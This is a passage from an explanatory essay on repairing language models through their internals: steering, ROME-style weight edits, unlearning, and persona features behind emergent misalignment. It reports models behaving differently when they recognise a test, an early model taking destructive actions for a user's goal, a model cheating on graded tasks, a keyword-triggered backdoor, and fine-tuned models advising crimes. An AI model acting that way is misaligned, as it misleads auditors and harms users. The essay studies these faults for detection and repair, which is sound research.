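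How well steering works depends on which individual activations it changes. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B averaged 83.96% accuracy on commonsense and maths questions when the paper's method selected the activations to steer, and 79.08% when they were selected at random. Selecting the activations that differed most between contrasting examples gave 83.12%, so this simple comparison achieved most of the gain over random selection.

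Researchers can also train the direction v, adjusting it until the steered model produces the answers in a set of examples. This takes more computation than averaging, but it optimises the model's behaviour and not just how well v separates the examples.

### Finding a usable strength

If α is too small, nothing visible happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a benchmark that balances these risks. The model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer. Another language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

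overall score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. With invented ratings, the results for one direction might look like this:

| Strength α | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best of these strengths is 5, although the concept is more prominent at 10. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, using five instructions to choose the best one and five others to score it. With every steering method, higher strengths made the answers less relevant. In later layers the concept rating mostly kept rising with strength, while in earlier layers it rose and then fell.

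Xenos and colleagues attribute this kind of damage to activations leaving their natural range. When a property lies along a curve, as the days of the week do, even a moderate push in a straight line can move activations out of that range. To choose the strength, they require at least 85% for both fluency and relevance, then take the setting with the strongest effect. This rule suits a repair better than the harmonic mean, because a stronger effect can't make up for answers that fall below the minimum.

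Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model* that weak steering sometimes improved a model's results on unrelated tests. Reversing the steering direction removed the gains or turned them into losses, so the gains came from what the direction represented and not simply from disturbing the activations.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* compared steering with unguided methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. These are the average overall scores:

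| Method | What it changes | Score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model receives | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained transformation | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights, through small trained additions | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along a trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.239 |
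| Dictionary item | Activations | 0.165 |
| Probe | Activations | 0.098 |

Prompting was clearly ahead, and its lead was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model, where it scored about 1.07. The probe came last in this table even though it was one of the best methods at detecting the concepts, scoring 0.94 on a test where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Whether a method counts as steering or fine-tuning is partly a matter of labels. Wu and colleagues call LoReFT fine-tuning, even though it works by changing activations, and Yang and colleagues call it steering. Whichever label is used, the successful interventions on activations were the ones that researchers had trained to produce the right answers.

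The benchmark also favours prompting in one respect, because developers train chat models to follow instructions and mentioning a topic on request is an easy one. Most of the directions it tested come from examples of a concept rather than from an account of how the model works, so the low scores are stronger evidence against these ways of finding a direction than against mechanistic knowledge in general.

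Some of the dictionary items may have been mislabelled. *AxBench* relied on automatically generated labels, which Wu and colleagues say often miss abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched dictionary items to tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the items that matched best. Steering with these items scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so part of the improvement probably came from simpler concepts.

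Wu, Yu and colleagues changed how the intervention is trained, so that the model prefers the steered answer when the direction is added and the original answer when it is removed. This substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on models of up to 27 billion parameters. When used to suppress a concept, the method also withstood jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions) that defeated suppression by prompting. A user can tell a model to ignore its instructions but can't cancel a change to its activations so directly.

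The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) varies the steering strength from token to token, depending on the activation. Yang and colleagues found that one version beat prompting on *AxBench*'s own measures. They then added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, and compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without greater average side effects. On the larger model, the best-known setting of the token-by-token method raised the concept rating by 1.30 points and worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their range. This average gives eleven measures equal weight, so a developer who cared about only a few of them might rank the methods differently.

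Steering also did more damage outside the conditions in which researchers set it up. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the difference of averages still brought in the concept about as well on the smaller model. But the loss of relevance, on the 0–2 scale, grew from 0.27 to 0.61. With prompting, the loss grew from 0.11 to 0.20.

Xenos and colleagues report the most favourable results for steering. Their method outscored prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested, but not on *AxBench*, where it scored 0.78 to prompting's 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B. In 20-turn conversations with another model, 80% of the steered model's final replies were both fluent and on the concept, compared with 71% when a standing instruction in the prompt was used instead.

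However, the prompts may have been a weak baseline, because they were short instructions, while the researchers tuned the steering separately for each concept. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting for truthfulness lowered the score from 79.5 to 71.9, which suggests that a better prompt was available.

As a general replacement for prompting, steering therefore hasn't met the fifth premise of the argument from medicine. The case for steering is stronger where developers need an adjustable effect, or one that users can't easily override. All these comparisons used fairly small models, and the *AxBench* scores suggest that larger models may respond even better to prompts.

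### Correcting errors that the activations reveal

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether steering could correct dangerous mistakes, a less artificial goal than mentioning a bridge. They gave language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. A program searched each response for words indicating that the model had recommended urgent action.

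Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. But a probe on its activations distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The information needed to catch most of the missed hazards therefore seemed to be present. The researchers tried four ways of making the models act on it:

- **Named concepts.** Steerling-8B, a second model, passes part of its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. The researchers set the 20 most relevant to chosen values.
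- **Dictionary items.** They trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen and set the 20 items most strongly associated with hazards to their usual level in correctly flagged cases.
- **Activation patching.** They shifted Qwen's activations at layer 22 from the average for missed hazards towards the average for flagged ones.
- **A truthfulness vector.** They added a direction calculated in the same way at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

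The last two are nearly the same intervention at neighbouring layers. For the named concepts, the table covers only the cases written by a doctor.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, best setting | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Dictionary items | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
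| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The named concepts did no better than random ones, and their best setting was zero, which switched the hazard concepts off. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the labels show what drives the model's advice. Changing the dictionary items had no effect. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensated, but the change may also have been too small, or the dictionary may have been too poor because it was trained on only 62,662 activations.

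The truthfulness vector was the most successful, but it corrected only 19 of the 79 missed hazards. At strength 1, a random direction did about as well, correcting seven missed hazards and spoiling seven correct answers. At strength 5, the vector corrected ten more answers than it spoiled, while the random direction spoiled more than it corrected, so the vector's effect at higher strengths probably wasn't just noise. These counts leave out harmless messages, so a model that flagged every message would correct all 79 errors and spoil no correct answers. Developers would therefore also have to check for false alarms.

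The gap between what the activations contained and what the model did was probably smaller than it looks. Many responses recommended urgent action in words the program missed, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. A better program raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%. About 40 of the 79 supposed errors may therefore have been correct answers, and some of the fixes may only have changed the wording.

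The probe's score may also overstate how well it detects hazards, because hazards made up 66% of the cases written by a doctor but only 6% of the real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished between these two kinds of text would score about 0.83.

Even so, the study is good evidence that reading a property and correcting the behaviour are separate problems. None of the four methods identified the parts of the network that turn a recognised hazard into advice, so the study tested the third premise without first establishing the second. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person, which would use its information without changing the model's activations.

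### Steering as an experiment

Steering has to meet a much lower standard in an experiment than in a repair. Researchers can use a few prompts, compare the direction with random ones and accept some damage, provided the damage doesn't explain the result. A repair has to work for every user for as long as the model is in service. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with dictionary items "controlled" damage, which makes it less useful in a product, but they still value it in research as a causal test of whether a feature is labelled correctly.

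Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an earlier, simple test of this kind. When researchers turned up a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet began talking about the bridge. This supports the feature's label, but suppressing an already active feature, as in the rhyme experiments, is a better test of whether the model relies on it.

Auditors who suspect that a model behaves well because it has recognised a test need a way to suppress that recognition. Anthropic's auditors had this suspicion about Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects of suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, both in scenarios that tempt it to misbehave and in longer audits. Auditors can use the results without deploying the steered model, because they are estimating what the ordinary model would do if it took the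 situation to be real.

Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also studied suppression in Claude Mythos Preview, after looking for signs of awareness that the model did not put into words. Auditors can't rely on the model's text to reveal such awareness. In the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant awareness of being tested that the model did not always express. Steering a model by subtracting a direction could increase misbehaviour by disrupting the model in some other way. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size helps to rule that out.

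Anthropic also used steering to investigate why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. The researchers had obtained emotion vectors by comparing the model's activations on stories whose characters felt different emotions. Activity along the vectors for positive emotions increased before destructive actions. To test whether this was more than a correlation, the researchers steered the model with the vectors. Adding vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while adding vectors for negative emotions, rigour or systematic thinking made them less likely.

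The experiment concerned destructive actions, so it doesn't show how a model steered towards negative emotions in every conversation would treat someone who wanted help with an essay. A developer would need to test for such side effects before using this steering as a repair. The vector for rigour sounds safer, but it would need the same tests.

Other features from the investigation would be even harder to use in a repair. Some were active when the model broke the rules, but steering showed that their effect depended on the context. In some cases they made the forbidden action more likely, and in others they made the violation more salient, so the model became cautious or refused. Suppressing these features everywhere could therefore prevent some destructive actions and cause others.

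## Changing the weights directly

Unlike steering, a weight edit does not need to be reapplied, but the developer has to choose the right weights. The third premise of the argument from medicine is that knowing which part is responsible shows where to act. Researchers have tested this mostly by editing facts, because it is easy to check whether a model still places the Space Needle in Seattle.

### How ROME finds and changes a fact

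The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Their procedure, causal tracing, is activation patching between two runs of the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In one run they added random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable. They then restored one original activation at a time and measured how far that probability recovered.

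Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

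ROME treats such an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The key is the list of neuron activations that the subject's name produces, and the value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream in response. A grid of weights, W, turns one into the other, so that value = W × key. To change a fact, ROME replaces W with a grid that gives the key k a new value v and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

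new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia. They obtained k by averaging the activations for the subject's name after 50 random openings. They found v by optimisation, searching for an output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Because v is found this way, ROME doesn't require anyone to know what the numbers in it mean.

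### A worked edit

Suppose W and C are both the identity, which leaves every vector as it is. The edit should give the key k = (1, 0) the value v = (0, 1):

- error to correct: v − Wk = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)
- change to W: first row (−1, 0), second row (1, 0)
- new W: first row (0, 0), second row (1, 1)

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
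| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The edited key has its new value, and the perpendicular key (0, 1) is unaffected. But (1, 1) overlaps with the edited key, so its value changes too. If (1, 0) stood for the Space Needle and (1, 1) for another Seattle landmark, changing the stored location of the first could also change that of the second.

C is meant to limit this. If the key (1, 1) is very common in ordinary text, C⁻¹ turns the update almost entirely towards (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). The rows of the new W are then close to (0, 1) and (1, 0). This W still maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and now leaves (1, 1) alone, but it changes the value of the rarer key (0, 1) to (1, 0). A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid common keys, but keys for related subjects can still overlap.

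To measure side effects, Meng and colleagues built a set of 21,919 false statements and tested 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one. The third gives the percentage in which the old answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
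|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three. Knowledge neurons, which also uses the model's internals to choose what to edit, barely changed the answers. Human raters judged text from the ROME models to be more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from the models given the limited fine-tuning.

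### Whether location predicts where to edit

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average it worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, the same place tracing had identified. They took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether the best layer for editing an individual fact is the one where tracing locates it. They found that the traced location barely predicted where editing worked best. They also point out that a successful edit at a traced location does not show that the location was necessary or the best one available.

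The two results are compatible. If the middle layers are good places to edit almost any fact, the averages will agree even when tracing a particular fact doesn't help choose where to edit it. It is less clear what the mismatch implies about the model, and there are at least three possibilities.

The tracing may have been wrong, because adding noise to a name puts the model in an unusual state. An activation that can restore the answer in that state may not be where the model normally gets it.

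Editing a layer may also change a model's answer even if that layer doesn't store the relevant fact. Suppose layer 6 adds 5 points to the score for "Seattle" and no other layer contributes. An edit to layer 12 that adds 8 points to "Paris" would change the answer but leave the stored fact untouched. Similarly, in drug research, Greka's team treated an inherited kidney disease by targeting a molecule other than the mutated one.

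Or the question may have been badly posed, because a fact need not be stored in a single layer. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If five layers each raise the score for "Seattle" by one point, there is no good answer to which of them holds the fact. Tracing and editing also test different things, since tracing restores an old answer and editing imposes a new one.

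The second explanation seems most likely to be at least partly right, because ROME optimises v to produce the new answer and may be able to do so from many layers. Whichever explanation is right, causal tracing did not show which layer to edit for a given fact. This counts against the third premise for factual edits, but the result covers only one way of locating one kind of behaviour, so it doesn't show that better accounts of a mechanism would be equally unhelpful.

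### Consequences and repeated edits

A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would conclude that it was now in Italy, but a model edited to hold the same fact often fails to draw that conclusion. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a paper on unlearning, cites research in which a premise is edited and the model is tested on what follows from it. Studies of this kind by Zhong and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues found that models could repeat an edited fact and still fail questions that depended on it.

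ROME's design explains part of this. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A question that mentions only Seattle does not produce the key for the Space Needle, so the model does not use the new value.

An edit may also lead the model to make other claims that nobody intended. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This fits the edit, but it would be false even if Curie had worked in medicine, unless the developer also meant to change the history of vaccines.

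Further edits can undo earlier ones. In the worked example, a developer might notice that (1, 1) now has the value (0, 2) and use a second edit to restore it to (1, 1). With C still the identity, every entry of the new W is 0.5. The second edit succeeds, but the value of (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), halfway back to what it was before the first edit. The value of (0, 1), which the first edit had left unchanged, also becomes (0.5, 0.5).

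Later methods handle many edits better by calculating them together. MEMIT, ROME's successor, can change up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). But calculating edits together does not remove the overlap between keys. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examines ROME, MEMIT and two other methods in a small transformer trained on synthetic facts, where edits can disturb how the model represents things they were not meant to change.

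### Fine-tuning with a better procedure

Much of the case for these methods rested on fine-tuning's poor results in comparisons like Meng's. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, 2026) argues that researchers had been running fine-tuning badly. They trained the model on one fact until it had learned that fact completely, then moved on to the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning goes through all the examples repeatedly and adjusts the weights a little each time.

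A made-up example with two weights, a and b, shows why this matters. The model gets the first fact right when a + b = 2 and the second right when a = 3. Both weights start at 0. Training on the first fact alone moves both weights to 1. Training on the second then moves a to 3, so a + b is 4 and the model has lost the first fact. If training keeps alternating between the two facts, the weights approach a = 3 and b = −1, where the model gets both right.

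Yang's team corrected the procedure and then tried fine-tuning every layer of three language models, with five choices of which part to train. They could add new facts by training almost any part, which is more evidence that researchers can learn little about what a model stores in a place from being able to edit it. But the side effects depended on the location. Training the MLPs in the middle and later layers most consistently preserved the models' other abilities, so the team adopted that as their method. They found this location by trying every option, without relying on an explanation of how the models recall facts.

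The method had a higher success rate than MEMIT and five other editors in every setting on sets of 3,000 edits, beating the next best by 33.7%. It was also about 50 times faster than methods that locate a fact before editing it. It remained reliable with 100,000 edits and on a model with 72 billion parameters, while the other methods scaled poorly beyond 7 billion. The fifth premise therefore looks doubtful for updating large numbers of facts, because an approach that needs little knowledge of the mechanism does better.

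### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Developers sometimes want to remove certain knowledge from a model altogether, such as how to attack computer systems. Unlearning is further training or another change to the weights meant to do this. Developers usually judge it by whether the model stops giving the right answers, but that doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone.

Shone and Dunlap used 1,987 multiple-choice questions to test 23 models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘*, 2026). When asked to pick a letter, some models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

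They found two main ways in which unlearning hid the knowledge. In some models, any text about cybersecurity set off a disturbance that spoiled the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test seemed to work this way. In other models, the answer appeared to form in the middle of the network, and changes near the output then suppressed it. Four methods suppressed it by strengthening neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

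Shone and Dunlap also found that two of the unlearning methods had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a single direction. When they removed that direction, the right answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state also made the right answer rank first again on some questions.

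This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone, because removing one direction could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions. Tests that retrain the model are more open to doubt. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, show that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so knowledge that seems recovered may be newly learned.

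In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried to avoid this problem by retraining models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost and testing them on others that could not be inferred from these. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. But one of their four datasets, which paired random names with birthdays, repeated names with different dates. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* includes their correction. After they fixed the dataset, they could no longer recover the birthdays, so unlearning did seem to have removed them. These birthdays may be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training because the models learned them through fine-tuning.

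Researchers also disagree about what counts as removal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats knowledge as erased if no prompt can recover it, even if a little fine-tuning can. By that standard a method called NPO erases knowledge, but Shone and Dunlap class it among the methods that suppress answers near the output. Meeting the looser standard may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it gives much less protection when the weights are public, because anyone can retrain the model or undo the suppression.

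Removing a fact completely may not be enough if the model can infer it from others. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested models that had undergone unlearning of facts about particular people. For famous people, the models named the supposedly forgotten person in their reasoning more than 74% of the time and used the name to reach the answer. They never named obscure people, but still got 60% to 90% of the indirect questions right. To prevent this, a developer would also have to remove some of the facts that support the inference, many of which may be harmless and useful. Inc. Russia reports a similar difficulty with the neurons involved in recalling a fact, which also process other information.

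### Edits made by AI models

In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could repair another language model by editing its weights. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* credits the work to Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and collaborators. OpenAI supplied the model but did not run the experiments.

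The faulty model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeated the same piece of reasoning until it ran out of space. The Russian report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that Astra used Python to inspect the weights and study the model's attempts at practice problems. It found a direction in layers 15 and 19 associated with the repetition and adjusted it, changing 131,072 of roughly 800 million weights. The researchers tested the model before and after with the same settings for generating text:

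| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |

Before the edit, only 7% of the model's answers finished within the limit, so its original score was a poor measure of what it could do. The edit did not teach it mathematics. When the researchers tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck, they found no significant improvement. That model's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault.

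The Qwen edit is still a good example of the third premise holding, because the fault had a cause in an identifiable place and changing that place largely fixed it. It is less certain that editing the weights was worthwhile. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings for choosing each next token, and those settings are much easier to change than the weights.

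It is also hard to tell how much the repair depended on understanding. Astra could run the model and test its ideas, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that search alone may find a helpful edit. In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) replaced the AI editor with a fixed procedure that measures the weights and activations, tries a standard repair and reverses it if tests show too little gain or too much damage. The procedure chose the right kind of repair in 83.3% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a 27-billion-parameter language model with the same tools.

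Yao also proves a limit on where such edits can work. If two inputs produce identical activations at some layer, no change to that layer's weights can give them different outputs. A model that has identical activations for a scam and a real bank message at layer 10 has to be repaired in an earlier layer, even if the bad answer shows up clearly in later ones.

AI-made weight edits have so far made it easier to see what changed than fine-tuning does, but they have not produced better results. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), AI editors taught weaker models new tasks by changing their weights, sometimes only a few thousand of them. Completed runs matched fine-tuning, but the edits worked across different wordings only when the editor knew which wordings the test would use. The paper concludes that the approach "adds legibility,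 not accuracy". On *WeightBench*, a set of 42 tasks by Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), leading models could read small networks and write simple control programs as weights, but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

Goworek and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a fault and identifying it. They gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish whenever it met a certain keyword. Astra could read the weights but not run any code. When the harmful examples had been mixed in throughout training, it picked the right model in all 10 attempts. When they came only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck, and it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing too early. A developer who edited the weights to fix that supposed fault would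 have left the gibberish in place.

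## Using knowledge of the internals to guide training

Developers who edit weights directly have to calculate a new value for each one they change. They can instead leave those values to ordinary training and use knowledge of the internals to influence what the model learns. For the flattering chatbot, they could lower the reward for answers that set off a flattery probe, or block the flattery direction during fine-tuning so that the model learns the rest of what the data teaches without learning to flatter. Either way, they have to recognise flattery inside the model, but they don't have to know how to rewrite the parts that produce it.

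### Emergent misalignment

This approach is most attractive when training teaches a model more than its developers intended. In 2025 Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

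Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad data outside code has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were bad.

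The effects of narrow bad training do not always spread this far. Astral Codex Ten also describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version, except when the prompt presented an ethical question as something a grader would score.

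### The toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary items:

1. They recorded how active each item was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers.
2. They selected the 1,000 items whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
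4. They steered the misaligned models away from the same ten.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks in which a user asks the model to play a persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. The features also affect different behaviours. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while one of the sarcasm features made it give false answers.

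Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a bad character, because such a character would give that advice, and the model also takes on the rest of that character's behaviour.

Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones close to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona directions before any narrow fine-tuning and compares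 their effects with those of random directions, which makes it much less likely that the directions are just a by-product of the misalignment. For emergent misalignment, then, there is unusually good support for the second premise of the argument from medicine, that researchers can tell responsible parts from mere correlates.

The feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

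Reversing the fault, however, required no knowledge of the feature. The OpenAI researchers took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour remained slightly above its original level after further training, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Even so, an unguided repair that needs so few examples weakens the case for a guided one once developers know that a model is misaligned.

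### Blocking or supplying the persona during training

Developers would usually prefer to prevent the fault. A small invented example shows why it spreads and how two guided methods try to stop it. Suppose a model has two adjustable weights, p for a bad persona and c for bad car advice alone:

- score for bad car advice = 3p + c
- score for suggesting crimes = 3p

Both weights start at 0, and training on the examples raises the car score to 10. Training changes each weight in proportion to its influence on that score, so p rises three times as fast as c. Training stops at p = 3 and c = 1. By then the crime score has risen to 9, although no example mentioned a crime.

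Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks the persona while the model trains:

1. The developers find a direction v for the unwanted concept.
2. Whenever the model processes a training example, they remove v from its activations by projection.
3. Training adjusts the weights as usual. Changes that act only through v can't affect the output, so training has no reason to make them.
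4. After training, the developers stop removing v and run the model normally.

Preventative steering, from *Persona Vectors* by Chen and colleagues (2025), does the opposite. Developers add the unwanted direction during training and stop adding it afterwards, as *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) explains. Because the added direction already supplies the persona, the model learns less of it from training. If the direction supplies 9 of the 10 points in the example, training has to supply only one.

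| Training | p | c | Car score afterwards | Crime score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Concept ablation | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Preventative steering | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Concept ablation lets the model learn the narrow lesson but prevents that lesson from spreading. Preventative steering also stops the model from learning most of the bad car advice, because the persona already supplies it. The model still has to learn anything the persona doesn't supply, such as the names of car parts, from the examples.

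The example assumes that v captures the whole persona and that training can't build it again elsewhere. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026), a study from Goodfire, tested that assumption on DINOv2, an image model. The researchers trained it to tell land birds from water birds using pictures in which every land bird was on land and every water bird was on water, so it could succeed using the background alone. Removing the background direction worked nearly as well as training on balanced pictures when the layers below the ablation were frozen. When those layers could change and the researchers erased the direction in the middle of the network, a probe along the original direction no longer detected the background, but a more flexible probe still did.

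This is a severe test because the background predicted the right answer in every training picture. A persona may be less useful to a language model than the background was here, and training would then be less likely to rebuild it.

Preventative steering has side effects that ordinary ability tests miss. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested it against hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in three models. The models' general knowledge and coherence hardly changed. But steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than it reduced hallucination. This unintended change seems welcome, but developers would want to check whether the models had also begun to refuse harmless requests. Steering against sycophancy produced small shifts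 in safety, whose direction depended on the model and the test.

Inoculation prompting is an alternative to both methods that doesn't use knowledge of the model's internals. Developers add an instruction to misbehave to the training examples, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction, and leave the instruction out after training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls this the leading defence against emergent misalignment. However, the misbehaviour can return when someone restores or paraphrases the instruction.

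### Flattery that no single example teaches

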